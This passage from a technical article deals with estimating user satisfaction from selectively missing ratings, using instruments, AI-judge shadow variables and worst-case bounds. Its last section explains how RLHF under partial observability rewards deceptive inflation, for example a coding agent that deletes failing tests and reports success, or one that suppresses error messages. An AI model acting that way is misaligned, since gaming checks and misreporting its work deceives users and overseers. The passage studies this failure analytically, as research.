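He suggests several instruments that machine-learning data may already contain, such as the annotator, the batch, or deliberate randomness in what a system collects. But if one annotator skips more pairs than another and is also stricter, the annotator's identity affects the judgement as well as the labelling, and the exclusion restriction fails. Batches are safer if the developer assigned items to them at random.

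Sometimes there is no candidate. Howe fitted the model to public tables of benchmark results, where researchers choose which results to report. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation went to its limit of 1 or −1, which often happens when the data cannot determine the model's parameters.

### Rating requests shown at random

A developer can create an instrument by asking randomly chosen users for a rating. Random choice ensures that the request is unrelated to the quality of the answer, but the request could still affect the judgement. For example, a user might give a thumbs-down because a pop-up interrupted their reading. The request should therefore come after the user has had time to judge the answer, and the developer must log everyone who saw it, including those who ignored it.

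For thumbs ratings, even a perfect instrument is not enough to determine how many users are satisfied. Showing users the request adds two counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but also two unknowns, the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users respond to it. Estimating the number of satisfied users therefore requires a further assumption, such as Heckman's normal distribution. A simpler one is that the request persuades the same share of otherwise silent users whether they are satisfied or not.

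Suppose that share is 20%. For every 1,000 answers, the request then adds 137 thumbs-up from the 686 silent satisfied users and 54 thumbs-down from the 270 silent dissatisfied ones. The developer sees 151 thumbs-up and 84 thumbs-down with the request, compared with 14 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down without it. The difference is 191 ratings, 72% of them positive. Under the assumption, these are a fair sample of the silent users. Applying 72% to all 956 silent users gives 686 satisfied users, and adding the 14 who rated unprompted gives the true total of 700.

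If 10% of the satisfied and 20% of the dissatisfied give a rating because of the request, only 56% of the extra ratings are positive. The estimate is then 55%, much better than 32% but still 15 points too low. The developer can look for this problem by randomly varying how insistent the request is. If more insistent requests bring in a different mix of ratings, the simple assumption is wrong. If nearly everyone answers the request, the assumption is almost unnecessary because few users remain silent.

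Published work on instruments in language-model training addresses a different bias. In discussing labels that are missing not at random, Frauen and colleagues cite *Aligning as Debiasing* (2024), by Yu Xia, Tong Yu and others (not the group that developed debiased DPO), as an instrumental-variable framework for removing confounding during alignment. It aims to make language models produce less toxic and stereotyped text, which it attributes to associations in the training data and in prompts. It uses the reward model as the instrument, comparing the rewards of an initial model with those of an altered one. The method takes the reward model as given, so it does not correct for missing judgements in the reward model's training data. To use it, a developer would already need a reward model free of selection bias.

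### An AI judge as a shadow variable

An instrument affects labelling but not the judgement. A *shadow variable* is the reverse: it is related to the judgement but has no further connection with labelling once we know the judgement and the recorded facts. (Some statisticians confusingly call it a "nonresponse instrument".) In symbols, a shadow variable Z satisfies

P(S = 1 | X, Y, Z) = P(S = 1 | X, Y).

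In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) propose using an AI judge's verdict in this role. The judge can read every answer, rated or not, and its verdict need not be accurate.

Suppose a judge approves of 90% of satisfactory answers and 30% of unsatisfactory ones. The developer doesn't know these rates for the whole log, but sees the judge's verdicts on all 1,000 answers, including the 44 rated ones. The table gives the expected counts.

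| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 12.6 | 9 | 720 |
| Judge rejects | 1.4 | 21 | 280 |

Let each thumbs-up stand for a satisfactory answers and each thumbs-down for b unsatisfactory ones. If the judge's verdict is a shadow variable, the same a and b apply whatever the judge decided, and the weighted ratings must reproduce both totals:

12.6a + 9b = 720

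1.4a + 21b = 280.

The solution is a = 50 and b = 10. The 14 thumbs-up therefore represent 700 satisfactory answers, and the 30 thumbs-down represent 300 unsatisfactory ones. The rating rates are the reciprocals of the weights, 1/50 = 2% for satisfactory answers and 1/10 = 10% for unsatisfactory ones.

The residual correction described earlier fails on such ratings because it assumes that the judge's average error is the same on rated and unrated answers. That error may differ here because the two groups contain different mixes of good and bad answers. The judge's approval rate among good answers does have to be the same in both groups, as does the approval rate among bad answers.

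*Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015), a paper on the classical theory of shadow variables, expresses the shadow-variable assumption through an odds ratio. In the example, the odds of approval are 14 to 30 among rated answers and 686 to 270 among unrated ones, so the odds ratio is 0.18 and its logarithm is −1.7. Under MAR, the logarithm would be zero. The assumption allows any value, but requires it to be the same whether the judge approved or rejected the answer.

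### Completeness and weak judges

The method also needs the equations to be independent, which statisticians call *completeness*. Suppose a judge approves of 60% of good answers and 60% of bad ones. The equations become 8.4a + 18b = 600 and 5.6a + 12b = 400. The second is two-thirds of the first, so many pairs of weights satisfy both.

A finer rating scale requires a judge with more possible verdicts. Five-star ratings have five unknown weights, one for each number of stars, but a judge that says only yes or no supplies two equations. The developer would need a judge with at least five possible verdicts that supply five independent equations. *Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data* (2026) states the general rule that a shadow variable needs at least as many values as the variable with missing entries. It also notes that one can instead assume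 a formula for the odds ratio. For example, if each extra star changes the odds of rating by the same factor, only two unknowns remain. When the equations do not determine the weights, they can still limit the possible approval rates, as the next section explains.

A judge can satisfy completeness and still be nearly useless. Suppose a poor judge approves of 620 of the 1,000 answers, including 9 of the 14 with a thumbs-up and 17 of the 30 with a thumbs-down. The equations again give weights of 50 and 10, and the correct total of 700 satisfactory answers. But if the judge had approved of 10 thumbs-up answers instead of 9, the estimate would have been 361. If it had approved of 8, the solution would have contained a negative number of unsatisfactory answers. The estimate from the accurate judge varies much less. If that judge approves of 12 or 13 of the 14, the whole numbers on either side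 of 12.6, the estimate is 75% or 67% respectively.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) studies this loss of precision in general. Bücker objects that statisticians usually treat a shadow variable's relevance to the outcome as either present or absent, when it varies greatly in degree. As relevance falls towards zero, the right answer remains identified, but the data carry less and less information about it. Citing earlier work, Bücker notes that a valid confidence interval must then widen without limit, and that intervals from the usual standard errors can be badly misleading.

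He separates this from the precision lost to unequal weights, which would remain lost even if the developer knew the rating rates exactly. In the running example, weights of 50 and 10 make the 44 ratings about as informative as 26 equally weighted ones. A better judge would not change that figure, but it would reduce the additional noise from estimating the weights.

### When a judge's verdict can serve

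Researchers cannot confirm the exclusion condition from logs, because checking it requires the judgements of users who stayed silent. Bücker reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and showed how the condition can fail. A lender uses applicants' characteristics to predict repayment and accepts those who score well. The characteristics related to repayment therefore affect selection directly, so they cannot serve as shadow variables. He found no usable shadow variable in that study or in a second, much larger one.

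The same problem arises if a developer uses an AI judge to decide which answers to send to annotators. The judge's verdict then influences which answers are labelled, so it fails the exclusion condition and cannot be used to correct for labelling that depends on the judgement itself. But if the developer chooses answers by the recorded verdict alone, the labels are missing at random given that verdict, and ordinary weighting works provided that both approved and rejected answers have some chance of being selected. The exclusion condition is more plausible for thumbs ratings, because users decide whether to rate without seeing the judge's verdict.

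It can fail there too, because the judge and the user read the same text. Suppose some bad answers look convincing, so the judge approves of them and fewer users complain. Let dissatisfied users rate 5% of the bad answers that the judge approves and 10% of those it rejects. With the accurate judge, the estimate rises from 70% to 75%. This error is modest compared with that of the raw approval rate, but it would be larger with a less accurate judge.

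Chen and colleagues advise developers to ask the judge about the service itself, such as whether the answer was correct or completed the task. Details about the user's personality or past behaviour might improve the judge's predictions, but they could also predict who leaves ratings, which would undermine the exclusion condition. The developer should record such influences on rating separately and include them in X. For example, if users seldom rate long answers and the judge favours them, the developer should solve the equations separately for long and short answers.

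### Prior knowledge of response rates

A developer who knows how often satisfied users leave a rating needs no instrument or judge. In the running example, that rate is 2% and 1.4% of answers get a thumbs-up, so the true approval rate is 1.4/2, or 70%. Knowing only the ratio e₀/e₁ is also enough. Multiplying the raw approval odds of 14 to 30 by that ratio, which is 5 here, gives 7 to 3.

Morandi and Viswanathan, at Cisco, use such approximate knowledge in a Bayesian model. The model starts with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each unknown, and updates it with the counts. It groups conversations by topic and lets quality and rating rates differ between topics, so each topic has its own two equations in three unknowns. The informed priors put the rating rate at around 7% for satisfied users and about 2.5 times as high for dissatisfied users. Both priors are wide, with roughly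 two-thirds of the probability between 4% and 11% for the rate and between 1.4 and 4.6 for the ratio. The prior on quality is vague.

They tested the model on responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored every response. They counted responses that scored at least 7 out of 10 as good, which made up 62.5% of the sample. They then simulated users who rated honestly but selectively. Satisfied users rated 2% to 12% of responses, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users rated more often by a factor that also varied by topic. The table shows the error, in percentage points, in the estimated share of good responses as the largest possible value of this factor increases. The "vague priors" column covers four models without the informed priors.

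| Largest factor | Raw ratings | Weighting by topic | Vague priors | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.8–10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 13.0–26.7 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 22.2–33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 16.4–35.9 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the range for raw ratings as 25 to 43 points, but its detailed results start at 2.5. With a factor of 1, satisfaction has no effect on whether an output is rated within a topic, and the informed model did worst because its priors corrected for a bias that did not exist. At the other settings it did best, with errors of 4 to 13 points. In 50 repetitions with a factor of up to 10, its 95% intervals always contained the true share, but they were typically about 40 points wide, which would often be too wide to tell a mediocre system from a very good one.

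The results also illustrate why fit is a poor guide to the accuracy of an estimate. With a factor of up to 10, a model that assumed MAR within each topic predicted held-out counts almost as well as the informed model, but its estimate was 26 points too low and its intervals missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

The test favoured the informed priors because the simulator drew satisfied users' rating rates evenly between 2% and 12%, and the prior was centred exactly on their average, 7%. Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated this value on a historical window for the simulator, which a developer with real users may not have. In the running example, a rate of 7% for satisfied users would imply an approval rate of 20%. A ratio of 2.5 would imply 54%, and the range from 1.4 to 4.6 would imply 40% to 68%.

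For a new deployment, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the dashboard by assuming that about half of all answers are good. The rate for satisfied users is then twice the share of answers with a thumbs-up, and the ratio is the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. In the running example, these come to 2.8% and 2.1. But using either number to estimate approval from the same log gives 50%, as it would for any log, because that was the starting assumption. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the procedure isn't circular because the priors are wide enough to cover average quality between 30% and 70%. The wide priors make the interval better reflect the uncertainty, but they don't add any information about where in that range the truth lies.

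The developer can make the priors informative by measuring the rating rates independently. A random survey like the one suggested earlier for copied answers would give both e₁ and e₀ if nearly everyone replied. At rates of 2% and 10%, the survey would need a large sample, because even 1,000 replies would include only about 14 satisfied users who had rated.

Morandi and Viswanathan expect such rates to carry over to new models as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. That may be too optimistic. According to the study of Claude conversations described earlier, the mix of people who rate can change as models make fewer basic mistakes. A developer would therefore need to repeat the measurement from time to time.

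The deployment Morandi and Viswanathan cite, with a measured quality of 34% and a "true" quality of 83%, is weak evidence for the size of the problem. Both figures come from a 2025 defensive publication (a document that discloses an invention to stop others from patenting it) by Morandi and S. Gupta. The 83% is the output of a correction method, and Morandi and Viswanathan report no independent measurement that confirms it. If selective rating explains the whole gap, dissatisfied users must have rated about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones, compared with about twice as often in the BlenderBot data.

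## How much can be said without knowing why labels are missing

A developer who has no trustworthy instrument, AI judge or survey can still work out which approval rates are possible. The first step is to separate what the log shows from what it doesn't:

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = 1) · P(S = 1) + P(Y = 1 | S = 0) · P(S = 0).

In the running example, the first product is 1.4%, the share of answers with a thumbs-up, and P(S = 0) is 95.6%. The log contains no information about P(Y = 1 | S = 0), the approval rate among silent users, so that rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall approval rate is therefore between 1.4%, if no silent user approved, and 97%, if they all did. These are the limits given in the previous section, and only new data or an assumption can narrow them.

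The same reasoning applies to an average rating on a scale from 1 to M. Each missing rating could be as low as 1 or as high as M, so the interval of possible averages has width (M − 1) times the share of missing ratings. Suppose 10% of users rate answers from 1 to 5, and their average rating is 4. The average over all users is then at least 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 and at most 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.9.

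The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of these worst-case bounds in 1989. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recalls that three statisticians had suggested a similar calculation for surveys in 1954, and that one of them, William Cochran, later judged the results too wide to be useful. Manski thinks researchers should report a wide interval if credible assumptions don't support a narrower one. He considers MAR rarely credible for non-randomised data, and thinks researchers often adopt it because it gives a single number. Molenberghs and colleagues, who found that MAR worked well for the Slovenian survey, would instead use it for the main analysis.

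An interval from 1.4% to 97% accurately reflects what is known, but it is too wide to help anyone decide whether to release a chatbot. It is mainly useful as a baseline for measuring how much each assumption narrows the interval.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds. The table does this for the running example.

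| Assumption about who rates | Possible approval rates |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% to 97% |
| The rating rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users differ by a factor of 10 at most, in either direction | 4.5% to 82% |
| Dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate | 32% to 97% |
| Dissatisfied users are between 1 and 10 times as likely to rate | 32% to 82% |
| Dissatisfied users are 5 times as likely to rate | 70% |
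| Satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate | 32% |

As before, the figures come from multiplying the recorded odds of approval, 14 to 30, by the assumed factor. A factor of 10 gives odds of 140 to 30, or 82% approval. Knowing only the direction of selection raises the lower limit from 1.4% to 32%. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) uses this kind of knowledge, along with response rates and known population averages, to tighten bounds in surveys.

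A developer may also know that some labels are missing for reasons unrelated to the judgement. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studies an HIV survey in Malawi in which some results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away. Treating those results as missing at random narrows the bounds without assuming anything about the other missing results. Suppose a developer tries to ask the users who received 1,000 randomly chosen answers whether they were satisfied. A technical fault stops the question from reaching 300 of them, 100 ignore it, and 420 of the 600 who reply say yes. The worst-case interval for the share of satisfied users is 42% to 82%. If the fault occurred at random, the 700 who received the question are a fair sample, and the interval shrinks to 60% to 74% (420/700 to 520/700).

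An instrument can narrow the bounds even when it cannot determine the approval rate. The randomly shown rating request in the previous section produced 151 thumbs-up and 84 thumbs-down per 1,000 answers, which limits approval to between 15% and 92%, whatever made people respond. The interval for users who did not see the request, 1.4% to 97%, must also contain the true rate, because both groups saw equally good answers. That interval is wider at both ends, so it doesn't narrow the bounds here, but in other cases one group can set the lower limit and another the upper. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose patients' survival rates lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the three groups have the same rate, it must be between 50% and 60%, with the lower limit coming from the widest interval. If the intervals had no rate in common, the assumption of a shared rate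 would be false.

### Justifying the factor

The table rows that limit the factor form a *sensitivity analysis*, which varies an assumption that the data cannot test and shows how the conclusion changes. The developer can also start with a question, such as whether most users are satisfied, and find the factor at which the answer changes. Most users are satisfied if dissatisfied users are more than 30/14, or about 2.1, times as likely to rate as satisfied users. It may be easier to argue about whether the factor exceeds 2.1 than to agree on its exact value.

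For ratings on a longer scale, the factor can limit how much the chance of labelling varies between any two people. Aronow and Lee introduced this approach in 2013, and Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017) apply it to a Chilean university entrance test in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*. The 847 students from the Aymara minority who took the mathematics test in 2008 scored 502 on average. If some Aymara students were up to nine times as likely as others to take it, the average for all Aymara students would lie between 410 and 591. Assuming that the scores of all Aymara students are distributed symmetrically narrows this to between 426 and 578. Such assumptions about shape help less with thumbs ratings because, as Miratrix and colleagues note, plausible ones are less common for yes/no outcomes.

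The factor has to come from outside the log. Other deployments offer some guidance, but the factor varies among them. It was about 2 in the BlenderBot data and may have been about 9.5 in the deployment that Morandi and Viswanathan cite. Factors in that range would put approval in the running example between 48% and 82%. But at the consumer-goods firm that Hong and Potteiger studied, satisfied customers may have been more likely to rate than dissatisfied ones, which would make the factor less than 1.

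Online marketplaces also show that the factor can be less than 1. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood developed a method for estimating reporting bias on sites where buyers and sellers can rate each other. A summary of their work by the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2008) describes eBay's rate of positive reviews as unrealistically high. A buyer who complains there may get a complaint in return. Chatbots don't rate their users, so eBay's figure may not apply to them.

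The factor may also change over time. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) argue in *Learning from Online Ratings* that a negative rating for a well-regarded eBay seller makes later buyers more likely to rate, especially those whose own experience was bad. Chatbot users do not normally see each other's ratings, but news coverage of a faulty update might have a similar effect. The random survey suggested earlier would provide the most direct evidence.

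### Bounds from an imperfect AI judge

The shadow-variable method in the previous section needs a judge with at least as many useful verdicts as there are possible ratings. Chen and colleagues drop that requirement. Their *weak shadow variable* must still meet the exclusion condition, but it may be too crude to determine the answer.

Suppose users can rate an answer as poor (1), fair (2) or good (3), while an AI judge can only approve or reject it. Users rated 50 of the 1,000 answers in the log.

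| | Rated poor | Rated fair | Rated good | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 2 | 7 | 18 | 680 |
| Judge rejects | 18 | 3 | 2 | 320 |

Let each poor rating stand for a answers, each fair rating for b and each good rating for c. As before, the weighted ratings must reproduce the judge's totals:

2a + 7b + 18c = 680

18a + 3b + 2c = 320.

Each weight must also be at least 1, because a rated answer stands at least for itself. Two equations cannot determine three weights, and every b from 1 to 94 has a matching a and c. A *linear program* finds the smallest or largest value of a sum under constraints like these. Solving one for each extreme gives a lowest possible average rating of 1.98, with 940 of the answers fair, and a highest of 2.45, with only 10 fair. Without the judge, the average could be anywhere from 1.05 to 2.95, so the judge's yes/no verdicts make the interval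 about three-quarters narrower.

Completeness would guarantee a single solution. Without it, the two programs search all the solutions for the lowest and highest values. The width of the resulting interval therefore depends on how informative the judge is. If its verdicts were random, the two equations would contain the same information and the interval would be the worst-case one. Verdicts from a second judge would add equations and could narrow the interval but never widen it.

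One of Chen and colleagues' simulations used a six-point scale and a yes/no signal. The bounds on the average were 3.89 and 4.13, and the true average was 3.90. The midpoint of such an interval is a convenient guess, but nothing makes it more likely to be right than any other point in the interval.

Chen and colleagues also allow limited violations of the exclusion condition. Among users with the same opinion, the odds of staying silent may vary with the judge's verdict, but for each verdict they must be within a factor of e^ρ of the group's overall odds. With the accurate judge from the previous section, a factor of 1.5 (ρ ≈ 0.4) turns the single figure of 70% into an interval from 57% to 79%.

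### Estimating the bounds from a sample

The equations hold exactly only for unlimited data. In a small sample, chance can make them inconsistent, as when 8 approvals among the 14 thumbs-up led to a negative number of unsatisfactory answers. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the equations with a penalty for violating them, and cap the weights so that a few ratings cannot represent an implausibly large number of answers. They choose the smallest cap that appears not to change the bounds.

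The bootstrap, the usual way to measure sampling error, repeatedly draws samples from the data with replacement, each as large as the original. It can fail here because a tiny change in the counts may switch the program from one extreme solution to another. Chen and colleagues instead recompute the bounds on much smaller samples drawn without replacement. In a simulation of the lower bound, one-sided 90% confidence limits held 82% or 95% of the time with the bootstrap, depending on the side, and close to 90% of the time with the smaller samples. A confidence region for the whole interval combines a lower limit for the bottom end with an upper limit for the top end.

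### The customer-service experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Annotators had rated every dialogue from 1 to 5, so the true average was known. To decide which ratings to hide, they had a language model play a customer with a given personality and state how likely that customer was to leave a rating. They also prompted language models to judge the overall quality of a dialogue, how well the system handled the request, or whether it solved the problem. The models judged from the viewpoint of the particular customer, a typical customer or a neutral auditor.

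The judges' verdicts narrowed the average interval by about 89%, from 2.05 points to 0.23. The midpoints had an average error of 0.06 points, about 41% lower than that of the classical methods for labels missing not at random. This error is about half the average distance from the midpoint to either end of the interval, which suggests that most intervals contained the true value, though averages alone cannot establish it.

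The comparison with classical methods is less impressive than it sounds because two of them were likely to struggle on data designed to violate their assumptions. Heckman's model used the judge's verdict to predict who would rate, but the verdict is related to satisfaction and so cannot serve as an instrument. A pattern-mixture model assumed that rated and unrated dialogues with the same verdict had the same average rating, which is close to assuming MAR.

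On a five-point scale, the worst-case width is four times the share of ratings that are missing, so the width of 2.05 also implies that about half of the simulated customers left a rating. If only 4% had, the interval would have been 3.84 points wide, and the judges' verdicts would have had to account for almost all the ratings.

### When a transcript predicts who rates

The exclusion condition fails if the transcript reveals something about a user's willingness to rate beyond how satisfied the user is. Someone who abandons a conversation may never reach the rating screen, and the judge may treat the unfinished conversation as an unsolved problem. A polite user who types "thank you" may be more willing to leave a rating, and the judge may treat the thanks as a sign of success. If an answer is hard to check, the user may not rate it and the judge may hedge.

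Solving the equations separately for finished and unfinished conversations, for example, would make the condition more plausible but leave fewer ratings in each group.

Chen and colleagues knew every true rating in their experiment, so they could test the condition. Among dialogues with the same true rating, they checked whether the judge's verdict predicted which simulated customers would respond. The test detected a violation in 11% to 47% of the combinations of prompt and judge, depending on which language model simulated the customers. The violations were small. For each prompt, the chance of responding varied with the verdict by less than 4.5 percentage points on average. When prompts described the particular customer, the verdict tended to predict satisfaction better, but it also predicted better who would respond. Prompts that used the auditor's viewpoint and narrow, factual questions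 worked best.

These results are encouraging for a service that half its customers rate, because a difference of 4.5 percentage points matters little there. Where only 4% respond, the same difference could double the rate. The test also had little power for dissatisfied customers, because only 146 of the 3,300 dialogues had a rating of 1 or 2. The simulated customers were language models, which may not decide whether to leave a rating the way people do. A developer who surveyed a random sample of real users could run the same test on their answers.

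### Bounds on accuracy and fairness

Worst-case reasoning can also show whether a better decision rule exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* considers rules that make yes/no decisions about people in two groups. Each rule is scored on its error rate for each group and on how differently it treats the two groups. The *fairness–accuracy frontier* is the set of combinations of these scores that no other rule can improve in one respect without making another worse.

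MAR and overlap are enough to determine a single frontier, whichever loss functions measure accuracy and fairness. Without assuming MAR, the paper obtains bounds for a specific case, in which the outcome is yes or no, accuracy means the share of correct decisions, and fairness means deciding yes equally often for both groups. The rate of yes decisions can be calculated without labels, so only the error rates are uncertain. The paper describes the region of points that lie on the frontier for some pattern of missing labels. Different points may require different patterns, so a curve drawn through the region need not be a possible frontier.

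To test an existing rule, the paper assumes that every missing label agrees with the rule's decision, which is the case most favourable to the rule. Suppose a filter passes all 100 answers of some kind, and annotators have judged 70 of them, finding 60 bad and 10 good. In that case, the other 30 are all good, so blocking this kind of answer would cause 40 errors and passing it would cause 60. Blocking is therefore more accurate whatever the missing labels are. If the existing rule is off the frontier under every pattern of missing labels, the paper constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups, and no less fair, under every pattern.

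This guarantee is rarely available for chatbots. If annotators had judged only 40 of the 100 answers and found them all bad, the other 60 could still all be good, and blocking all 100 would cause 60 errors, compared with 40 from not blocking them. If labels cover less than half of every kind of output, no alternative can guarantee better accuracy. The bounds also require labelled examples of both outcomes for every kind of case, so they don't apply to a lender that rejects everyone below a threshold. The October 2026 draft proves these results but leaves the estimator that doesn't assume MAR to further work.

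### Choosing when the intervals overlap

If the intervals for two responses overlap, the data do not show which one people prefer. A developer who has to choose one anyway needs a rule for deciding under uncertainty, and reasonable rules can lead to different choices.

Suppose approval of concise answers lies between 50% and 60%, and approval of detailed answers between 40% and 90%. A cautious developer might use *maximin*, which picks the option with the better worst case, here concise answers. *Minimax regret* instead picks the option with the smaller possible loss from choosing wrongly. The developer could lose at most 20 points of approval by choosing detailed answers (60 − 40) and at most 40 by choosing concise ones (90 − 50), so this rule picks detailed answers. More data of the same kind would not settle which rule to use, because that depends on which mistakes the developer most wants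 to avoid.

A language model can also give some users one kind of answer and the rest the other. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) shows that, with missing outcomes, minimax regret gives everyone the same option only if that option is better under every possible pattern of missing data, and otherwise splits people between the two. Here, Manski's formula for the split gives detailed answers to two-thirds of users, which reduces the largest possible loss from 20 points to about 13.

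In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove that in a broad class of problems with normally distributed sampling error, ignoring all the data is optimal under the cautious rule. When the bounds are wide enough, infinitely many decision rules achieve minimax regret, and all of them sometimes choose at random.

Ordinary reward training hides this choice because it gives every response a single score. Suppose dissatisfied users are between 1 and 10 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and the factor may differ between kinds of answer. By the log-odds formula, the true gap between two scores can then differ from the fitted gap by up to log 10, or 2.3 points, in either direction. A developer can therefore rank two responses from the ratings only if their fitted scores differ by more than 2.3 points. In the earlier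 example of blunt and flattering answers, the fitted gap was only 0.92 points, so the developer could not rank them. If the developer assumed that the factor was the same for both kinds, they would rank one above the other even though users like them equally.

Cautious decision rules do not correct the error on their own. With factors from 1 to 10, approval lies between 32% and 82% for blunt answers and between 54% and 92% for flattering ones. Both bounds are higher for flattering answers, so maximin and minimax regret would both choose them if the developer had to pick one style. Splitting by minimax regret would still make 68% of answers flattering, compared with the 98% that strong optimisation produced earlier. To remove the bias, the developer would need evidence that users are less likely to mark down a bad answer when it flatters them.

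## When the evaluator sees only part of the outcome

Labels can be misleading even when every output has one. Suppose a coding agent deletes three failing tests and reports that all the tests pass, and the user reads the report and presses thumbs-up. The log then contains an honest label (S = 1), but the user judged the reported outcome rather than the real one. This error would remain even if every user rated every answer. Every labelling probability would then be 1, so weighting would change nothing.

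In this setting, the person judging an outcome sees only part of it. This differs from Poirier's partial observability, described earlier, where the analyst lacks information, and from *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), where the AI system cannot see the user's beliefs and goals.

### What standard training learns

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the main mathematical account. Let h be the full history of what the system did and caused, G(h) its true value to the evaluator, and o(h) the part the evaluator sees. The evaluator has beliefs b(h | o) about which histories could lie behind the view o, and values that view at the average

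V(o) = Σ b(h | o) · G(h).

Given two views, the evaluator chooses the first with probability σ(V(o₁) − V(o₂)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to these averages.

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw the full histories, so it fits scores r that make σ(r(h₁) − r(h₂)) match the recorded choices. With unlimited comparisons, the gap r(h₁) − r(h₂) must equal V(o(h₁)) − V(o(h₂)), so r(h) equals V(o(h)) plus a constant. Training then favours the policy whose work looks best on average, even if another policy's work is better. DPO learns from the same choices and has the same problem.

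An example from Lang and colleagues shows how an evaluator who sees only part of the outcome can reward hiding an error. An agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Success brings the total to 11 points and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. If the installation then fails, the total is −5, because the user dislikes hidden errors, but the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the drivers. Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees this log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or hid a failure. The evaluator then values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is higher than the −4 for a visible failure.

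| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average | Average as judged |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors makes the work half a point worse but raises the evaluator's rating by a full point, because the evaluator rates a suspiciously silent log at −2 and a visible failure at −4. The incentive would disappear if the evaluator thought a silent log had more than a five-sixths chance of hiding a failure, because they would then rate it below −4.

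### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong. They define a history's overestimation error as the amount by which the evaluator overrates it, and its underestimation error as the amount by which the evaluator underrates it. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does and has a higher average overestimation error. In the CUDA example, hiding errors raises that average from 0 to 1.5 points. The definition does not require the system to intend anything.

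*Overjustification* means reducing underestimation in a way that lowers true value. In a second example, an agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a mathematics package. Success adds 5 points, failure subtracts 1, and each is equally likely, so an attempt adds 2 points on average. A successful installation normally leaves no message. The agent can make it print a long log as proof, but if the log annoys the user enough to take off 1 point, the average falls to 1.5.

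If the evaluator thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success, a silent log looks worth 0.5 points. RLHF then selects the attempt with the long log, which looks worth 1.5 points, over the quiet attempt, which looks worth −0.25 on average. If the evaluator thinks the chance is 90%, a silent log looks worth 4.5 points, and RLHF selects the policy that never tries to install NumPy, which is a case of deceptive inflation.

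Assuming that each history always produces the same view, Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. How good a policy looks minus how good it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This difference is larger for the best-looking policy than for the truly best one, so the best-looking policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

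An evaluator who knows the policy is harder to mislead. A user who knows that the agent always tries CUDA and suppresses errors will treat silence as certain failure and value it at −5. The user will then value the policy at 3.0 points, its true average. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that a person who knows an assistant's policy can form well-calibrated beliefs even if the assistant withholds observations. If the policy changes between rounds, the person also needs to know how it changes, which is a demanding requirement for someone rating a model in training.

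They also show that an assistant with exactly the user's goals may sometimes do best by withholding an observation. For example, it may simplify the choice for someone who makes more mistakes with full information. Penalising all withholding would therefore sometimes discourage useful behaviour.

### What the judgements leave undetermined

A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could fit V(o) instead of pretending that the evaluator saw everything. The choices would then determine V(o) for every view, up to a constant, but V(o) may not determine G. Suppose we add an amount D(h) to the value of each history. If these amounts average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every view, every choice probability stays the same. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the set of such changes that the assumed form of the values allows.

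In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the evaluator's choices show only that their average value is 11 points. Values of 11 and 11 fit the data, but so do 1 for success with error messages on and 21 for success with them off. A developer who learned the second pair would still train the agent to hide errors. More comparisons of the same logs cannot show which values are right, just as a better fit cannot identify the right model when labels are missing not at random.

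The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. The value of a history there is the sum of the values of its steps, so histories with unmistakable logs determine the value of stopping after Python. If the evaluator values silence 0.5 points more than stopping and gives success a 10% chance, a quiet success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 points more than stopping. This calculation relies on an assumption about the form of the values and on having enough different logs to apply it. When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the developer's model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values.

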